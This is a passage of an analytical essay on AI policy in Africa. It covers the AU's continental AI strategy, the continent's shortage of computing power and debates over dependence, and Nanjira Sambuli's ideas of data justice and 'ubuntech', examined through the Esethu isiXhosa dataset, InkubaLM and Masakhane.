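African Union ministers adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. Unlike the convention, the strategy is not binding. Under it, member states are to write national AI strategies, train and keep AI specialists, make AI a national priority with domestic funding, support start-ups, and regulate the safety and security of advanced systems. The AU Commission's tasks include writing a five-year implementation plan, holding an annual conference on AI safety and security, and running workshops to agree African positions before major global meetings. Sambuli is not known to have commented on the strategy.

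The first phase, from 2025 to 2026, is for national strategies, governance frameworks and fundraising. The core projects begin in 2028, after a review in 2027, so it is too early to judge anything but the groundwork.

At adoption, six countries had their own AI strategies. By June 2026, more than a dozen African states had adopted some kind of AI policy, and Kenya and Ethiopia had tabled draft AI laws, according to allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026). But the OECD's *AI governance in Africa* finds that most African countries still have no strategy and that those with one struggle to put it into practice.

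African countries' progress on AI strategies was still uneven as the first phase neared its end. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had published plans, while South Africa had only a framework (Williams, 2026, *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans*). Kenya's plan includes a target of more than 100,000 km of optical fibre by 2027. Gabon was still finalising its strategy (Whitehead, 2026, *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*). In November, ministers of the East African Community had a draft regional strategy to consider (Whitehead, 2026, *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*). A regional strategy could strengthen bargaining power more than another national one if the members then negotiate with suppliers as a bloc.

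### Computing power, promised and installed

Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but very little of its compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI systems. CIPESA's *Why It's Not Yet Uhuru for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* puts the continent's share of data-centre capacity below 1% and says only 5% of its AI specialists have the computing power they need for complex work. Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, give Africa 2% of data centres, which may count buildings rather than capacity. Neither data-centre figure measures AI chips directly.

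The largest promised remedy is the Africa AI Fund. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments and their partners declared that they aimed to raise $60 billion from public, private and charitable sources to pay for infrastructure, companies, training and research. The fund did not yet exist, and the $60 billion was a fundraising target rather than available money. At the same summit, the Gates Foundation signed an agreement to invest $7.5 million in an AI centre in Rwanda. This was also a pledge, but it had a named funder.

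The University of Cape Town's public cluster has funders but was still being planned in mid-2026. Britain announced its investment in February. The £58 million that many reports attach to the project covers a whole British and Canadian programme, of which the cluster is one part (University of Cape Town, *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative*, 2026). Researchers and funders met in May to work out the design, but this was not a formal launch (Thwani, *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure*, 2026).

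Africa has some of the computing hardware needed for AI. Cassava Technologies, an African company, promised an "AI factory" in South Africa for June 2025, but that November a joint announcement with the Rockefeller Foundation (2025) still referred to plans to build it. By November 2026 Cassava had launched a site in Cape Town with 2,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, according to *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions* (Tredger, 2026). Boyd Chislett, a Cassava executive, said this was not enough, and that even 40,000 GPUs, a small number by American standards, would need over 100 megawatts of capacity. Cassava has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells such capacity, but the gap is clear. In Uganda, a national research cloud for AI has begun with GPU servers and storage (TechAfrica News, 2026).

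Other plans are less certain. Tech.africa's *400 NVIDIA GPUs to power a South African AI cloud* notes that the project's partners gave neither a start date for the service nor an investment figure. South African researchers may get access sooner through Finland, which has offered to help them use its Lumi supercomputer, according to van Rooyen's *A Finnish supercomputer could help close South Africa's AI computing gap* (2026).

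### Whether dependence would remain

Bulelani Jili of Georgetown University doubts that building all of this would give African states control. *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (Jani, 2026; the byline misspells Jili's name) draws on research in Kenya to argue that governments pursue independence through skills, infrastructure and regulation while foreigners still control the most important parts. Chinese companies build most of the networks, and American companies own most of the platforms and operating systems. African workers often get the low-paid jobs, such as labelling data. Training programmes can make the problem worse, because they bring foreign companies into public institutions and prepare people for the jobs those companies want done.

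The computing projects listed support Jili's argument. Cassava's factory uses chips from the American company NVIDIA, British and Canadian funders pay for the Cape Town cluster, and Lumi is in Finland. In its strategy, the AU says AI development should rely mainly on African investment but concedes that private African finance for it is insignificant.

Jili's account also weakens a premise of the bargaining argument, because a market can look competitive as a whole and still offer little choice in any one part of it. A buyer can pick a $20 Chinese phone over an iPhone, but most cheap smartphones run Google's Android, so they give a government little leverage to get better terms from Google.

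Sambuli's texts address part of this. The infrastructure paper recognizes the danger of new dependence, and its open standards would make suppliers easier to replace. An African stack would also put some systems under African control, which goes beyond training people to use other people's systems. Jili, too, describes African states as actively negotiating within limits rather than as powerless. But the paper's remedies are mostly the three he considers insufficient, and neither it nor the two articles explains how African companies would come to own AI models, chips or cloud services. At most, the texts support the view that African states can bargain for better terms while remaining dependent. Better terms would still help, because a government that can change supplier or keep its data is better off than one that can't, even if both run their software on foreign chips.

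### Growth and rights

The AU's strategy can also be criticized for putting growth before rights. Its subtitle refers to "development and prosperity", and none of its five requests to member states mentions human rights. The strategy does address rights elsewhere, listing surveillance among the risks of AI and calling, in one of its fifteen action areas, for ethical principles that respect human rights and dignity. Still, a government could fulfil all five requests without limiting its own use of AI against citizens.

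During the protests against Kenya's 2024 Finance Bill, activists built a chatbot that explained the bill clause by clause. Meanwhile, networks of accounts spread pro-government hashtags with AI-generated pictures, some of which suggested that Russia was involved in the protests. Tombe and Kilungu hold the state responsible for these posts, although the evidence they describe doesn't establish who ran the accounts. Their claim that the government ordered the internet shutdown is better supported.

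In her 2022 article, Sambuli writes that governments can either suppress and surveil their citizens or use technology to improve the prospects of a young population. On this view, rights cannot wait for growth, and a law against insulting the president harms a country economically as well as politically. She gives no figures for that harm, and a government that wants investment and surveillance may find suppliers willing to provide both. Kenya published its AI strategy the year after the shutdown, so the number of national strategies is a poor measure of how safe citizens are from their governments.

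## Data justice and ubuntech

A government that negotiates better terms with a foreign supplier can still hand over its citizens' data without asking them. In the TED talk *What ancestral intelligence can teach us about AI*, Sambuli discusses what developers owe those citizens. She almost certainly gave the talk at TED's 2025 conference, which Corporate Event News' *Humanity Reimagined* (2025) dates to 7–11 April.

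### Elephants and grass

The talk starts from the African proverb "When elephants fight, it's the grass that suffers." The elephants are the states and corporations competing over AI, and the grass is everyone else, along with the land and ecosystems they depend on. Sambuli had made a similar point about Nigeria's Twitter ban in 2022, but here she spends less time on the fight and asks what the grass needs. She suggests that powerful states and companies could help keep their ecosystems healthy, as real elephants do, and she doesn't ask for a world without them.

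Sambuli draws on ubuntu, or utu in Swahili, an ethical tradition in which a person is a person through relations with others. She extends this to relations with nature, and wants AI to benefit all of humanity and the living world.

Sambuli argues that data represents lives and cultures. She is responding to the saying that data is the new oil, which suggests a raw material open to whoever gets to it first. Her example is rural women who know a great deal about farming, medicine and looking after the land. She wants them to be visible in AI systems, but on their own terms. Her demands, which together make up data justice, are informed consent, a say in decisions and community ownership of the datasets.

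Ubuntech is Sambuli's name for technology built on ubuntu. She illustrates it with two African projects, and her demands suggest a rough test for others. A project would count as ubuntech if the people in the data had agreed to its use, could change or stop that use, owned the dataset and received something in return. A company that invited village elders to a workshop and then trained its model exactly as planned would fail. A Nairobi start-up that scraped the same villagers' social media posts would also fail, even though it was African.

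Wikipedia article counts support the complaint about visibility. In *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020) counted about 6.1 million articles in English and 1,487 in Igbo, a Nigerian language with 27 million speakers, as of May 2020. Per speaker, English had about 87 times as many. Luo, with 4.2 million speakers, had none. The counts are old, but developers train language models on text like this, and they have none to start from when a language has no articles.

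### Should data be like air?

At the April 2021 session, Jamaica's Cordel Green proposed a different comparison, treating data like air, free to all. On both his view and Sambuli's, data does not belong to whoever collects it, so both views are arguments against a platform hoarding its users' records. They conflict when a community holds the data itself, because Green's comparison would require the community to share it with everyone, while Sambuli's view would let it refuse access or charge for it.

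Data is like air in that copying a dataset doesn't use it up, but while anyone can breathe, training a model takes computers, engineers and money. Free data therefore most benefits those who already have all three. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) makes this case against open licences, which it says assume that all users have roughly equal agency. The Kenyan technologist Angela Oduor Lungati similarly wrote, in a passage read out on a University of Oxford podcast (2026), that fairer AI needs more representative data, but that collecting and sharing it "can also deepen exploitation".

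Withholding data also has drawbacks. One project produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect spoken in Namibia, with English translations. According to Rajab and colleagues, the team could not release them because no African-centred licence existed that would benefit the people who had made them. Withholding the sentences prevented their exploitation but also kept Namibian developers outside the project from using them.

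One compromise would be to apply Green's rule to weather records and public accounts, and Sambuli's to voices, family stories and medical knowledge. That would settle many cases but not all. The South African parliament's translated debates, for instance, are public records but also a valuable source of text in languages that have little of it.

### Ten hours of isiXhosa

With the Esethu Framework, the South African company Lelapa AI and its partners attempt a middle course. Its first dataset contains ten hours of speech in isiXhosa, one of South Africa's official languages. It shows in some detail who consents, who licenses the data and who profits.

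Four men and four women made the recordings. The team found them through existing contractor networks and an interest form. The speakers read articles from a government magazine aloud, mostly into laptops, and received what Rajab and colleagues call a fair rate. These eight evidently agreed to take part, but South Africa has about eight million native isiXhosa speakers.

That would not matter for most datasets, but it does if one takes ubuntu seriously, because a language belongs to more people than those recording it. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) argues more generally that if people are bound up with one another, one person's consent cannot justify extracting data and moving it abroad. Rajab and colleagues describe no body that could have agreed on behalf of the other speakers.

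The licence is better designed than the consent process. Anyone can use the recordings free for research and other non-commercial purposes. Companies need a separate agreement and must pay a fee, which the licence waives for African companies. The team found it hard to define an African company, and settled on companies registered and headquartered in an African country, plus companies elsewhere whose largest shareholding is African. The first test doesn't depend on ownership, so a foreign-owned firm registered and headquartered in Nairobi would seem to qualify.

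The curators, not the speakers, remain stewards of the dataset. All the money from commercial use must go into making more data in isiXhosa or, if the parties agree, other African languages. So the eight speakers get no royalties, though they may get more work. An African company could build a profitable voice assistant from their recordings without owing them anything.

It is also unclear whether there will be much money to reinvest. Rajab and colleagues report no sales, but they project that the dataset could grow from 10 hours of speech to 893 in a year. They assume monthly licence income that starts at 1% of the cost of the first dataset and rises by 20% each quarter. Over twelve months, that income would total about 16% of the first dataset's cost, enough to buy less than two more hours of speech at the same price. Reaching 893 hours would require far more income or far cheaper recording.

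By Sambuli's standard, Esethu does well on returning the benefits but poorly on ownership, since the speakers have no say over who gets a licence. It still gives them more than an ordinary open licence would, because a foreign company that wants to sell a product built on their voices has to pay for more recordings.

### InkubaLM and the case for small models

The first of the talk's two examples is InkubaLM, a language model that Tonja, Dossou and colleagues described in August 2024. It has 0.4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Its developers took inspiration from the dung beetle, which can move 250 times its own weight, and trained the model from scratch on isiXhosa, isiZulu, Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. Sambuli says it achieves strong results in sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative) and is consistent across languages. She takes it as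 evidence that a model can be useful without being huge.

Later results are much weaker. *Lugha-Llama* (2025), a paper on adapting large models to African languages, includes InkubaLM's scores on AfriXNLI, a test in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing among the three answers gets about 33%. InkubaLM scored at the level of chance, averaging 32.9% over 16 African languages and between 33.2% and 34.0% in the five it was meant to support.

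The instructions in that test were in English, which may have put InkubaLM at a disadvantage. A model can also fail at logic and still be good at judging whether a text is positive or negative, so the scores don't refute the claim about sentiment analysis. They do count against treating InkubaLM as a general substitute for bigger models.

By 2025 other developers were instead starting with a large model and teaching it more languages. AfroLlama, for example, is Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained further on English and the same five African languages as InkubaLM. This approach can also improve speech recognition. Rajab and colleagues took a Meta model that already covered isiXhosa and trained it further on less than eight hours of their isiXhosa recordings, and the share of words it got wrong fell from 35.6% to 31.0%. That error rate is still high, and the test used only 40 minutes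 of speech from two people.

Even an 8-billion-parameter model is small compared with the leading commercial systems of 2026, so a small general-purpose model trained from scratch is unlikely to be more accurate than them, though a small model built for one narrow task might be.

The better arguments now are cost and control. At two bytes per parameter, InkubaLM takes up 0.8 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap phone, while an 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 gigabytes. A clinic with a poor connection could run a small model on its own machine and keep patients' words on site. With a better computer, it could do the same with an adapted Llama, so control requires a model that the clinic can download and keep, but not necessarily a tiny one. The clinic still can't control whether Meta releases the next version, which may be reason enough to keep building models from scratch. Some researchers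 have continued to make open models for the region, such as the South African one in *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026).

### Masakhane and shared authorship

Sambuli's other example, Masakhane, is more convincing. It is a volunteer research network that began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning school, to build translation systems for African languages. In 2018, researchers at the five main conferences on language technology listed 2,695 institutional affiliations, of which only five were African.

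The network's first paper, *Masakhane* (2020), listed its authors in random order, "in rebellion against the status attributed to author order". It listed the symbol ∀ first, which means "for all" in logic and stood for the whole community. The larger paper that October kept the symbol, but it is usually cited as "Nekoto and colleagues", which omits the symbol and defeats its purpose.

By then more than 400 people from at least 20 countries had joined. They needed no qualifications, and someone who came looking for translated school materials could end up training a model. The October paper included 46 benchmarks, mostly for translation from English into 39 African languages. The 33 people who contributed benchmarks each chose the languages that mattered to them.

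Sharing the work this widely also improved the science. Eleven volunteers, often with help from family and friends, corrected 707 machine translations in ten days. Nekoto and colleagues had trained the Yoruba and Igbo models on about the same amount of text, and automatic scoring rated them similarly, at 38.6 and 34.9 (higher is better). When speakers corrected translations of a Covid-19 survey, the Yoruba output scored 85.9 against their corrections and the Igbo output only 11.9. The Igbo score was low because the model mixed the language's many dialects and the evaluator had to pick one. A researcher who didn't speak Igbo could not have found this out.

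Masakhane's record on ownership is mixed. Most of its models were trained on a collection of religious texts that translators had produced for missionary purposes, and a Google grant paid for some of the computing. Some members were creating their own data. A group of Nigerians was translating its own stories and theses into Yoruba and Igbo, and a Namibian was collecting phrases with Damara speakers about their clothing, songs and prayers. Those projects come closest to ubuntech. Authorship gives people credit, which is worth having, but it doesn't let them refuse a company that wants their data.

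### Who decides, and who would comply

The Igbo result also hints at the biggest problem with community ownership, which is deciding who speaks for the community. One evaluator had to choose a dialect to correct a survey, and a committee licensing "the Igbo dataset" would face the same choice with money at stake. A data trust run from the capital could easily end up like the large NGOs in Sambuli's 2021 essay. Njaaga reports in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* that a new Africa Public Interest AI Council will advise governments on participation, local languages and data ownership. The council may help, but someone must still choose its members.

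The best reply, which is not Sambuli's, is to give the steward less power. Esethu's contract specifies what the licence money is for, so anyone with access to the accounts could check whether it was spent on recordings without first settling who represents eight million people. The same approach doesn't work for consent, because an audit can't establish whether speakers in general would have wanted the dataset to exist.

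A second doubt is whether ubuntu yields any definite rules. Developers can learn from it that they should respect a community, but not what licence fee is fair or what to do when one woman wants to give her recordings away and her neighbours object. Sambuli's demands for consent, participation and ownership are more specific, but people can reach them without ubuntu, and some have. Esethu's licence, for example, draws on Māori data licences from New Zealand as well as an African one.

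Sabelo Mhlambi, a technologist who has written on ubuntu and AI, suggests a better answer. In an interview summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2020), Mhlambi said that building AI this way will often be slow, because it seeks fairness and consensus, "but that's fine". On this account, ubuntu works as a procedure of talking until people can accept the result. That suits an archive of songs better than a health line, because people who speak only isiXhosa go without the service while the talks continue.

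Powerful companies may ignore all this. Zishuo Yan, a reader commenting on They Say / I Blog, thought persuading them to accept limits would be the hardest part, because they still have strong incentives to put speed and profit first. Sambuli's answer in the talk, that elephants can learn to look after the grass, appeals to conscience but gives companies no reason to give up revenue.

Rajab and colleagues found only about 61 hours of public isiXhosa speech. This scarcity gives the owners of the Esethu data a somewhat better bargaining position, since a company that wants to serve isiXhosa speakers might pay for more recordings. But the company could instead hire eight people with laptops to make its own. And if it took the Esethu data without paying, the owners would have to prove it from the behaviour of a finished model, and could hardly get the recordings removed from that model.

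Governments are better placed to insist, since their purchasing rules could require the maker of a speech system to show where the voice recordings came from and what the speakers agreed to. Sambuli doesn't propose this in the talk. Such a rule would cover a health ministry's phone line, but not an app that people download themselves.
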